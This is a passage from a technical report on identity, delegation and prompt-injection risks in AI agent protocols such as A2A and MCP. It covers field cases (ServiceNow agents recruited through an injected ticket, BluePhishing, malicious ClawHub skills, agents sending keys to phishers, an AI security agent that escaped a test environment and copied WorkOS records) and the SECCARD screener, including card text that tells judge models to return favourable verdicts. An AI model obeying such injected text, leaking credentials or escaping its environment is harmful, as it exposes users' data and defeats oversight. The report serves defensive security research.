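The protocols used between organisations would have to carry the missing information. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* describes A2A's progress towards this. AGNTCY is an open project that develops identity software for agents, so it has an interest in filling the gaps it identifies.

Suppose the last seat costs 740 euros, and the payment agent sets its task to "authorisation required" until the user decides. This task state is probably older than version 1.0, because a gateway policy from the software company MuleSoft returns it in a message format that version 1.0 replaced, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

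A2A doesn't define what the user's approval covers. Her approval might apply to this one payment or every payment up to 740 euros, and it might last a minute or a month. The current working draft of the specification explicitly leaves the meaning of an approval to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol. By default, the draft also forbids agents to assume that an approval covers later messages in the same task.

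A2A messages also have no field for the operation the caller wants. An MCP request names a tool, so a gateway can apply a rule such as "payments need approval". An A2A request is mostly prose that the receiving agent has to interpret, so a gateway between two A2A agents can't reliably tell a fare search from a payment.

AGNTCY proposes two additions. In the first, the caller would declare which skill it wants to use and what the work may affect. This declaration could only narrow the caller's existing rights, since otherwise an attacker could gain rights by declaring more. The second is a token that would apply to one task and expire when the task ends.

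AGNTCY's existing software lets administrators choose which tools an agent may call and which calls need a person's approval. These permissions apply to the agent rather than to a particular task, so an agent allowed to make payments can make them in any task the policy doesn't flag.

### Finished standards and drafts

The IETF has published two of the building blocks, OAuth Token Exchange and DPoP, which ties tokens to their holders' keys. In September 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) completed another, guidance on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. None of these requires an agent to receive less authority than the agent that delegated to it.

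The IETF's work on agents themselves is still in draft. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe how to apply existing standards to agents without inventing new protocols. An IETF working group has adopted their draft and renamed it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved the contents. Still, the draft has considerable industry support, since Kasselman and colleagues include employees of AWS, OpenAI and Ping Identity.

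Another working-group draft would make it easier to connect agents from different companies. A firm usually has to register each of its agents with each partner and exchange a secret. Under the draft, an agent would instead identify itself with a web address where the partner can find its public keys. AGNTCY notes that MCP's July 2026 version already recommends this method, so a draft can affect real systems before the IETF finishes it.

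Individual drafts have less standing, because anyone can submit one. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping a verifiable record of every handover inside the token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines OAuth extensions to cover consent and delegation over several handovers. A further IETF draft would let one application delegate part of its authorisation to another.

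The OpenID Foundation's OID4VP is a protocol for presenting signed credentials. The A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) would use it when a task pauses for authorisation, but the extension is experimental and may change. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) explains that an agent could use such credentials to prove that an independent body had certified it, and the other side could check the proof without contacting that body. The proof would be only as reliable as the body's checks.

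NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a draft concept paper that consists mostly of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last longer than a single task. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate possible answers. Booth (2026) continued the work in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, part of a NIST blog series that has no binding force.

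Unlike the drafts that aim to narrow an agent's authority, *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes that an agent ask the user once for all the permissions a workflow needs. Users would have fewer requests to click through. But unless something narrows the permissions at each step, an attacker who takes over the agent early in the workflow gets all of them.

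## What has been observed in deployed systems

Most of the attacks described so far took place in test systems, where researchers decided who attacked and when. Evidence from products that people actually use falls into four grades:

1. A flaw found by researchers: someone has shown that an attack works on a real product, usually with their own test accounts.
2. Exposure measured at scale: someone has counted how many real agents, skills or accounts an attacker could exploit.
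3. An attack by real criminals: someone has caught attackers using the method outside a test.
4. Harm shown to have followed: a victim has lost money, data or a working service, and evidence ties the loss to the attack.

The grade depends on what happened, not on how bad it could have been. A flaw that left thousands of companies open to attack stays in the first grade if nobody is known to have exploited it.

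### Flaws that researchers found

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use for IT support and other internal requests. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni reported to ServiceNow that an outsider could act as any user of a customer's system if they knew that user's email address. The weakness was in connections ServiceNow had added to let other companies' agents reach its own agents over A2A.

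ServiceNow shipped these connections with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact any customer's system where the connections were active. The system then matched the caller to whichever account had the email address the caller supplied, without asking for a password or a second proof of identity. ServiceNow's official A2A entry point required a login, but an older chat interface led to the same agents and accepted the shared secret.

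In the demonstration, AppOmni used an administrator's identity to run one of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, which created a new account with full administrator rights. AppOmni said the flaw would have been fairly minor without the agent. An attacker could have sent messages to support staff under someone else's name, but the replies would have gone to an address the attacker didn't control.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on most of the systems it hosts within a week of the report and removed the ready-made agent. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and GCVE's public vulnerability record lists exploitation as "none". The flaw belongs in the first grade, although AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far.

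AppOmni also found an attack that doesn't require a broken login. ServiceNow's agents can recruit each other if they are in the same team and marked as discoverable. Agents that a company publishes to the same chat channel meet both conditions by default. AppOmni's researcher set up a user who could file support tickets but couldn't read other people's. This user filed a ticket containing an injected instruction to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the user's own.

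An administrator then started an agent that only sorts tickets. The agent read the instruction and recruited a more powerful agent that could edit records, and the confidential text appeared in the attacker's ticket. The agents ran with the administrator's permissions, so this was a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

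ServiceNow replied that it intended agents to behave this way, and it clarified its documentation. The attack works only if the agents' tools run without a person's approval, so a customer can prevent it by requiring approval for sensitive tools. Putting powerful agents in separate teams limits the damage. This case is also in the first grade. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists it as "risk research, not an incident report".

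The third case, BluePhishing, is more recent. The security company Proofpoint developed the technique itself and reported it in *BluePhishing* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) correctly describes it as a demonstration, and Antipov (2026), in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами*, adds that there is no evidence of its use in real attacks. This case is easier to misread than the first two, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, presents it as a crime in progress.

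The BluePhishing attack targets Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents identities in a company's Microsoft cloud. A developer creates a blueprint, a template that sets the permissions for a family of agents. Microsoft gives each blueprint permission to create agent identities. A criminal would write a blueprint and send someone at the target company a link to Microsoft's genuine approval screen. An employee who approves it can grant only the access they have, but an administrator can approve it for the whole organisation.

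According to Antipov, one approval could let the attacker create up to 250 agent identities inside the company without stealing a password. The attacker would also need the company's cloud identifier and details of an employee to name as the agents' sponsor. Proofpoint found that outsiders can learn such identifiers without breaking in. In the experiment, the new agents could read information about the company's users and groups.

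The company can control the original approval, but it can't separately withdraw the blueprint's permission to create agents. In Proofpoint's tests, Microsoft's administration tools also didn't show the user permissions that the new agents inherited, so an administrator who inspected one of these agents could underestimate what it could do.

The error is in the first grant. A stricter identity check wouldn't have helped much, because the approval screen, the blueprint and the resulting agents are all genuine. Microsoft planned to let ordinary users create blueprints by default from November 2026, which Antipov expects to give attackers more opportunities.

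Researchers have also tested agents that they set up themselves on real software. Varonis (2026) connected an OpenClaw agent to an email inbox and sent it classic phishing messages. Results were mixed, but the agent sent cloud keys and database passwords to an outside address in response to one casual email from "Dan". *Phishing the agent* (Daly, 2026) describes a test in which no attacker gave the agent instructions. When a web form asked for an email address, the agent also disclosed its password and access keys.

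### Exposed agent accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat, became popular very quickly in early 2026. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, Moltbook had misconfigured its database, so outsiders could read and change everything in it. The database held 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents.

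The tokens worked as bearer tokens, so anyone who copied one could post as that agent. Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails* reports that some private messages contained keys for OpenAI's services, which would have let a thief use an owner's account outside Moltbook. TechRadar's *AI agent social media network Moltbook is a security disaster* quotes Wiz as saying that Moltbook secured the database within hours. Moltbook needed more than one attempt because Wiz could still alter existing posts after the first fix.

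People could also pose as AI agents. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script, Wiz's Gal Nagli wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Wiz counted about 17,000 people behind the agents, an average of 88 agents per person if each token belonged to one agent.

This case belongs in the second grade because Wiz counted real accounts. The count shows how many agents an outsider could have impersonated, but not whether anyone other than Wiz did.

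### What skills declare and what they can do

Skill marketplaces are easier to measure than delegation chains because anyone can download the files. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, in July and August 2026. It excluded the most popular skills and those nobody installs, so its rates don't describe either marketplace as a whole.

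A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do. An agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox. Half of the skills could run commands on the user's computer, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could read passwords or keys. About one in ten combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination that the Frontier Model Forum's rule forbids for risky uses.

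Users can see little of this before they install a skill. Authors may list the tools that a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header did so (12.7%). The researchers compared those 770 lists with the functions they had inferred:

| How the list compares with what the skill can do | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves functions out | 300 | 39% |
| Includes functions the skill lacks | 147 | 19% |
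| Does both | 157 | 20% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

Li and colleagues classify 59% of these skills as "cloaked", because they have at least one undeclared function, and 39% as making a false claim. But the list names tools that the agent may use without asking, and it isn't meant to be complete. In at least one major agent, it doesn't block other tools. If a skill's author leaves a tool out, the agent will normally ask the user before using it. Listing too many tools is arguably worse, because the agent then won't ask before using tools that the skill doesn't need.

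The format also has no proper way to declare access to passwords and keys, so the researchers left that access out of the comparison. If they had included it, almost every skill that reads a password would have counted as cloaked.

A larger share of skills had a list on the ClawHub marketplace than on skillsmp (17.7% compared with 9.9%), but ClawHub's lists were more often incomplete (88% compared with 31%).

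The 59% depends on what a model inferred from files, and the sandbox confirms it only to a limited extent. A single session uses few of a skill's functions, and the researchers saw only about one skill in twelve run a command. Among the skills with lists, 91 used at least one function that the researchers could compare with the list, and 54 of those used at least one that wasn't on it.

Pandey and colleagues judged only 5.4% of all the skills malicious or suspicious. Undeclared functions are therefore weak evidence of bad intent on their own, because most of them probably come from careless or incomplete lists. An orchestrator that refused every skill with undeclared functions would reject many honest ones.

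Metano Labs, where three of the researchers work, built and runs the scanner. No outside party has evaluated it, and the researchers aren't releasing the individual scan reports, so nobody else can recheck the rates.

### ClawHavoc and stolen application secrets

The clearest attack by criminals is ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub in early 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 included instructions for the user to first install other software that the skill supposedly needed. That software was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords and other data from Apple computers.

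ClawHavoc is a clear example of capability spoofing. The attackers advertised skills with useful functions, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos, and hid a harmful one. They didn't need a subtle prompt injection, because people expect to install other software before a new program will work. Unit 42 points out that an installed skill can also act through the agent's logged-in sessions, since nothing stops the skill from using the agent's authority.

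By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, some of which posed as security scanners. The number had more than doubled, but ClawHub had grown faster, so the malicious share had fallen. Other counts vary widely:

| Who counted | What they examined | Share judged malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills from the first weeks | About 17% |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 11.9% |
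| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | About 7.7% |
| Pandey and colleagues, summer | 2,362 skills on ClawHub | 3.6% |
| Pandey and colleagues, summer | 6,309 skills on ClawHub and skillsmp | 5.4% |

The ClawHub rows can't be read as a steady improvement, because each group used its own definition and sample. Pandey and colleagues' 3.6% includes every skill with any sign of a threat, and across both marketplaces about a third of the skills with such signs were openly offered as hacking tools. Their human review of flagged skills wasn't finished, so the share of false alarms is unknown. When they scanned 89 skills again, the verdict stayed the same for 84% of them.

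Their evidence on missed threats is better. They randomly chose 140 skills that had been judged harmless, read them in full and found no threats. The formula used for challenges then gives an upper limit of about 2.1% on the miss rate.

A much stricter count gives a much lower figure. As Pandey and colleagues summarise it, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) collected 98,380 skills, picked out 4,287 that looked suspicious and ran them with fake passwords as bait. These tests confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. This is a minimum, because the initial screening may have missed some malicious skills and others may do nothing harmful when tested.

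Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes criminals who used an AI tool called ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for secrets that applications use to log in through OAuth. The criminals' agents then used the stolen secrets to log in as those applications and act inside the companies that owned them.

Here the attacker's agent impersonated an ordinary application, not another agent. The companies' systems accepted it because the secret was valid. Sender-constrained tokens would have helped only if the applications' private keys hadn't leaked as well.

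### Why no case reaches the fourth grade

Both criminal cases belong in the third grade. Koi's counts show how many malicious skills were on offer, but not how many people installed one or what they lost. Microsoft's summary describes actions inside compromised companies but doesn't mention any theft of data or money. Some victims very probably suffered losses, since criminals rarely keep expanding a campaign that earns nothing, but this is an inference rather than a documented harm.

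Such gaps are likely because most of the reports come from companies that sell protection against the problem they describe. AppOmni's article on agents recruiting each other recommends AppOmni's own monitoring product, and Proofpoint sells software to oversee what agents do. Some of the findings have outside support. ServiceNow fixed the first flaw and confirmed the behaviour behind the second, and according to Unit 42, Trend Micro separately found Atomic Stealer in skills on ClawHub. But the companies' commercial interest affects which problems they study and how dramatically they describe them, and they have little reason to publish attacks that failed.

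Victims, by contrast, have an incentive to stay silent. If a travel firm's payment agent obeyed an impostor, reporting the incident would mean admitting the mistake to customers, so the firm may prefer to refund the money quietly. Vendor reports probably inflate the first grade, then, while victims' silence keeps the fourth small.

The record is also skewed towards what is public, such as skill marketplaces and the 310 Agent Cards in one survey. It therefore overrepresents skills and includes almost no handovers between companies.

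Even a victim that wants to report an attack may be unable to identify the agent responsible. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) explains that the person who starts an agent and the identity under which it acts are often different. An employee with few permissions may start an agent that logs in to another service as the colleague who built it. That service records the colleague's name, and since ordinary logs don't link an action to the delegation behind it, an investigator may conclude that the colleague misused the account. Incident statistics probably already include some attacks through agents, misclassified as stolen passwords or employee misconduct.

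### Comparing this record with laboratory success rates

In several laboratory tests, attacks succeeded in nearly every trial. It may seem puzzling that the field record contains so few attacks and no documented loss, but the two kinds of evidence answer different questions. Suppose agents delegate $N$ tasks, attackers target a share $a$ of them, and a share $s$ of those attacks succeed. The number of successful attacks is

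$$N \times a \times s.$$

Every trial in a laboratory test includes an attack, so $a$ is 1 and the test measures $s$ for one particular system. Records from deployed systems don't include $N$ or $a$.

As a hypothetical example, if agents delegated a billion tasks, attackers targeted one in ten million, and every attack worked, there would be 100 successful attacks. If one victim in fifty went public, the record would contain two cases. It would also contain two cases if only a tenth of the attacks worked but attackers were ten times as active. A short list of incidents therefore can't show that the laboratory rates are wrong.

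The field cases give some evidence about the mechanisms. AppOmni's ticket attack closely resembles the laundering that Triedman and colleagues demonstrated in open-source frameworks. It worked in a commercial product with default team settings and the vendor's injection filter switched on, so the weakness isn't limited to researchers' sample code. But AppOmni reports no success rate, and the mixed results at Varonis show that an agent in a realistic setting doesn't fall for every attack.

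Criminals have so far used simpler methods than most of those studied in the laboratory. ClawHavoc relied on people installing disguised malware, and the attackers in Microsoft's report used secrets that developers had left in public code. Neither needed a forged Agent Card or a manipulated orchestrator. Attackers may see little reason to try more difficult methods while the easy ones still work. The more difficult attacks may also go unnoticed, because a misled orchestrator, unlike a malicious file, may leave only a transaction that looks normal.

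## Checking an agent before work is handed over

A misled orchestrator may leave little trace, so it makes sense to check an agent before it receives any work. At that point the orchestrator has little more than the Agent Card, but it can check who published the card and screen the text for signs of manipulation.

### How a signed Agent Card is verified

The travel firm signs its card with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Both sides have to run the calculation on exactly the same text. This is harder than it sounds, because software often reorders a card's fields or changes the spacing without changing the meaning. A2A 1.0 therefore prescribes a standard form, and the firm signs its card in four steps:

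1. It removes the signature field and most fields that hold only default values.
2. It sorts the remaining fields by name, deletes unnecessary spaces and writes numbers in a fixed format.
3. It signs the resulting text, together with a short header that identifies the signing method and the key.
4. It adds the signature to the card.

The orchestrator repeats the first two steps on the card it receives, then obtains the public key and checks the signature against the text. If someone has changed one letter of the network address, the check fails. It also fails on a genuine card if the orchestrator's software doesn't remove a default value.

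The documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, distinguishes signing an agent's card from encrypting the connection. An encrypted connection authenticates the server that the orchestrator is talking to at that moment. The signature stays with the card, so it can still be checked after a registry has stored the card and passed it on.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed this card and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the contents are true or safe. The travel firm could sign a description that contains a prompt injection.

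Signing a card is also optional, and so is verifying the signature. The signature field dates from version 0.3, according to Ghumare, and version 1.0 settled how to compute and check signatures. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an unsigned card conforms to the specification even if it fails the policy the recipient needs. The specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card. In AG2, developers must switch on both signing and verification.

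If an orchestrator accepts unsigned cards, even firms that sign theirs are exposed to tampering. An attacker who alters a signed card can't sign it again without the firm's key, but can delete the old signature. The orchestrator will then accept the altered card unless it has a record that the firm normally signs.

### Where the key comes from

A signature's header can include a web address where the verifier can download the public key. In Ghumare's sample code, that address is on the agent's own domain, which is convenient but lets a lookalike pass the check.

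Suppose an attacker registers a domain whose name resembles the travel firm's. The attacker copies the firm's card, replaces the network address, signs the card with a new private key and publishes the matching public key on the new domain. An orchestrator that downloads the key from there will find the signature valid. It has verified that the owner of the lookalike domain published the card, but not that the owner is the travel firm.

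Ghumare therefore recommends checking whether the signature is valid, then deciding separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. According to AG2's documentation, a signature ties the card to a key that the client "already trusts". The orchestrator needs the firm's key before it sees the card, perhaps from a contract or an earlier booking. It has no such key for an agent it has just discovered while the user waits.

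A domain's owner can also publish keys in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* describes a method in which the owner puts a public key in the domain's DNS record, and the agent's server proves that it holds the matching private key. This catches someone who has diverted the agent's traffic but has neither the private key nor control of the DNS record. A lookalike agent with its own domain and DNS record still passes. Agent Community also states that the proof doesn't authorise any action or describe what the agent can do.

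An attacker can also break into the real travel firm's website and replace its card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this more severe than a lookalike, because the attacker inherits the trust other organisations already place in the firm. If the firm keeps its public key on the same website, the attacker can replace that too. An orchestrator that had saved the old key would notice the change, unless the attacker had also stolen the private key.

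Even with a correctly identified key, the user has no one to hold responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that A2A has no way to attach obligations to the legal person behind each agent.

### Allowlists, registries and naming services

The simplest second check is an allowlist, a list of agents approved in advance. It stops the lookalike if it identifies agents by domain or key, but not if it identifies them by the name displayed on the card. An allowlist is practical for a company with a few regular suppliers, but it also excludes every good agent that nobody has reviewed, which defeats the purpose of discovering agents during a task.

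A registry can do this review for many orchestrators at once. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) describes a registry that issues an agent's certificates and records its key in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The travel firm could therefore watch the log for keys that someone else had registered under its name. When an orchestrator searches for an agent, the system drops candidates that have expired, come from an untrusted registry or don't support the required level of authentication, but it doesn't test whether the remaining agents can do the job.

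A registry could also require credentials from outside bodies. Wibowo and Polyzos describe a system that lists agents as financial advisers only if a recognised financial authority has issued them a credential. The orchestrator then relies on the authority instead of the agent's web address. This approach suits regulated professions better than fare search, because no authority certifies which agents find the cheapest flights.

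Naming services try to give every agent an identity that strangers can verify. *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, a 2025 paper, proposed certificates that tie an agent's public key to a verified name and organisation. The issuer can revoke these certificates. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, the service originated at GoDaddy, which sells domain names. The Linux Foundation (2026) adopted it as a project on 10 November, with support from eleven organisations. Sugue (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service for AI* that the specification also covers monitoring identity records for unauthorised changes and authentication between agents.

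The service is still immature. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the published specifications as drafts, and CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found only mock cryptography in the reference implementation. Even a finished version would not solve the lookalike problem. The attacker owns the lookalike domain and could presumably obtain a valid name for it, so someone would still have to know which domain belongs to the travel firm.

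A name helps identify who is responsible for an agent. CircleID describes a case at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. On 30 October 2026, an intruder copied records in bulk from one of its internal sales tools. WorkOS later said that the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. The company learned who owned the agent only because the researcher read the first notice and wrote to it. A verified name would have identified the owner immediately if the agent had presented it, but an escaped agent probably wouldn't do so unless the tool refused callers without a name.

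Several schemes are competing to provide these names. DNSid, from the domain company Identity Digital, has an agent's owner publish a single signed DNS record. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes others, including one from Verisign. In a proposal from Elliot Noss, former head of the domain company Tucows, an identity service confirms who operates an agent and must disclose how it checked. The IETF held a session on the subject in July but had not formed a working group by September. GoDaddy, Identity Digital and Verisign all earn money from domain names, so they would benefit if every agent needed one.

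### A survey of 36.1 million domains

Signature and name checks do not cover the text of a card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues studied the text of cards that organisations have made public. They requested a card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 310 different valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

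The study couldn't count agents on company networks or in private registries, and it probably missed many on subdomains. The researchers cite a 2026 LangChain survey in which 57% of professionals said they had agents in production, so most agents presumably don't publish a card this way. The researchers also don't report how many of the 310 cards were signed or required a login.

Two people independently labelled every card as benign, suspicious or malicious, based only on what it contained. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards (96.8%). That is less impressive than it sounds, because most cards were plainly benign. If both had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed about 83.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is

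$$\kappa = \frac{0.968 - 0.835}{1 - 0.835} \approx 0.80,$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. After discussing them, the labellers settled on 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein. It mixed ordinary marketing text and a claim of 94.7% accuracy with an instruction for readers to put Einstein first when recommending such tools. This is manipulation, but it looks more like aggressive advertising to machines than attempted theft.

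One card in 310 is 0.3%. If the cards were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.8%, with 95% confidence. The labels also describe only the cards' text, so a flight agent that secretly copied passports would be labelled benign if its card looked normal.

### Ten manipulations and the three layers of SECCARD

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sorted the ways of manipulating a card into ten types, based on earlier prompt injection research and the cards they had found.

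| Aim | Manipulation | What the publisher does | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence the choice of agent | Indirect injection | Adds instructions for the orchestrator's model | Judge model |
| | Ranking manipulation | Adds superlatives, comparisons or unsupported figures | Judge model |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Adds instructions for whatever software screens the card | Judge model |
| Misrepresent what the agent does | Skill deception | Lists skills that differ from the agent's real behaviour | Judge model |
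| | Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless alone but dangerous together | Judge model |
| | Out-of-context skills | Lists skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as crypto payments by a weather assistant | Rules and judge model |
| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises words with similar-looking characters | Rules |
| | Context pollution | Buries instructions in harmless filler | Rules |
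| | URL pivot | Uses a deceptive or redirecting address | Rules |
| | Metadata gaps | Leaves out details or makes them contradict each other | Rules |

The researchers then built SECCARD, which screens an agent's card in three layers before the orchestrator's model reads it. The first layer rejects any card that is missing one or more of the eight compulsory fields.

The second layer applies fixed rules. It converts lookalike characters to ordinary letters and searches for warning signs, such as commands, superlatives, private network addresses and very long descriptions. It also measures how many distinctive words each skill shares with the agent's overall description. Each warning sign adds points. The layer labels a card benign if the total is below 3, suspicious if it is 3 to 7, and malicious if it is 8 or more.

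The third layer is a judge, a language model that reads the card and gives one of the same three verdicts. It runs separately from the orchestrator and has no tools or memory. SECCARD sends it the fields most likely to influence an orchestrator, cut off at six kilobytes and marked as untrusted. Over 95% of the cards in the survey fit within that limit. If a card is longer, the orchestrator might read text that the judge did not receive, although the second layer should flag the unusual length.

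SECCARD lets deployers decide how to combine the verdicts from the rules and the judge models. For the Einstein card, the rules returned "suspicious" and the judge models returned "malicious".

### Why the detection rates range from 26% to 97%

The published detection rates cover only the judge models, not all three layers together. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine judges on three sets of cards.

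- **Real cards.** The judges rated the 310 cards from the survey, counting suspicious and malicious cards together as untrusted.
- **Planted attacks.** The researchers picked 60 benign cards at random from the survey. They made ten altered copies of each, one for every type of manipulation, and kept the originals as controls.
- **Synthetic cards.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 manipulated cards, some crude and some subtle. This set has no benign cards, so it can't measure false alarms.

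| Judge | Planted attacks caught | Controls wrongly flagged (of 60) | Synthetic attacks caught | Benign real cards wrongly flagged (of 282) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% | 17.0% |
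| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% | 44.0% |
| Phi-4 | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 14.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that 97.0% of attacks were caught on real cards and between 25.8% and 92.3% on synthetic ones. The first figure is the best judge's score, and the second is the range across all nine judges. Most of the gap comes from the choice of judge. GPT-5.5's detection rate was only 4.7 percentage points lower on synthetic attacks than on planted ones, and Mistral Nemo's was 7.9 points lower. On the same synthetic cards, Mistral Nemo's rate was 66.5 points below GPT-5.5's.

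Price and reputation are poor guides for choosing a judge. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small and fast model, caught more attacks than Claude Opus 4.8 in both tests. The judges also differed widely in how often they caught manipulations that resemble ordinary marketing. GPT-5.5 caught all 60 planted cases of ranking manipulation, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 75% and Phi-4 caught 17%.

The scoring is stricter than a cautious deployment would need, because a malicious card counts as missed if the judge calls it only suspicious. The verdicts are less reliable for telling malicious cards from merely suspicious ones. GPT-5.5 labelled almost 99% of the malicious planted cards as malicious, but it gave the same label to about two in five of the suspicious ones.

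The false-alarm rates need more scrutiny than the detection rates. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged one card out of 60 (1.7%), which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7.7%. It also wrongly flagged 5.0% of the 282 benign cards from the survey.

Other judges did far worse on the full set than on the controls. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate was 5.0% on the controls and 25.9% on the full set, while Claude Haiku 4.5's was 15.0% and 45.7%. The controls were a random sample of the same benign cards, and chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. The two tests probably differed in some other way, so the higher rates are safer to rely on.

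### Why most alarms may be false

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common malicious cards are. Let $\pi$ be the share of cards that are malicious, $r$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of honest cards that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a registry uses GPT-5.5 as the judge to screen 10,000 cards, of which 100 are malicious. At the published rates, it would catch 97.0% of the malicious cards, or 97, and wrongly flag 1.7% of the 9,900 honest ones, or about 168. Roughly 37% of the 265 flagged cards would be malicious.

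If only ten cards are malicious, the judge catches nine or ten of them but still flags about 170 honest ones, so only about 5% of the flagged cards are malicious. The table also shows the result with the 5.0% false-alarm rate from the full survey.

| Malicious cards in 10,000 | Expected number caught | Alarms that are real, at 1.7% false alarms | Alarms that are real, at 5.0% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
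| 100 | 97 | 37% | 16% |
| 10 | 9.7 | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With malicious cards as common as in the survey, one in 310, about 16% of alarms would be real at the lower false-alarm rate.

A judge can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the first example, only three malicious cards remain among the 9,735 that pass, so their share falls from one in 100 to about one in 3,200. A false alarm may do the user little harm, because the orchestrator can choose another flight agent, but it may seriously harm the rejected firm. The judge will often flag the same honest card every time it checks it, so the firm could lose business from every orchestrator that uses that judge.

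A registry could send flagged cards to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them. That is feasible for 265 cards, but a reviewer who finds one real attack in every 20 or 200 alarms may soon stop looking carefully.

### What a check of the text cannot see

The judge is a language model reading text that an attacker may have written, so the card can contain instructions telling it to return a favourable verdict. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of planted cards of this type and 89% of synthetic ones, while Mistral Nemo caught 20% and 23%.

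SECCARD limits the damage by giving the judge no tools, so an attacker who manipulates it can change the verdict but can't make it send an email. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also regard a successful injection against the judge as evidence of malicious intent, but this only helps if somebody notices the injection, and a "benign" verdict obtained by an attacker looks like any other. The fixed rules can't be manipulated in this way, but they miss manipulation that uses ordinary words.

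The tests also used cards that nobody had tuned to get past a particular judge. An attacker could run the judge's model privately and rewrite a card until it passed, much as an author can resubmit a rejected skill until a registry accepts it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

An agent can also change after the check. AgentLair (2026), which offers behavioural monitoring for agents, compares this to a familiar software bug in which a program checks something, then acts on the result after the thing has changed. A publisher could replace an approved card the next day. An orchestrator can guard against this by repeating the check whenever the card changes. But A2A also lets an agent give clients a longer card with extra skills after they log in, and a screener that reads only the public card will miss those skills. MCP servers can also update their tool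 lists mid-session.

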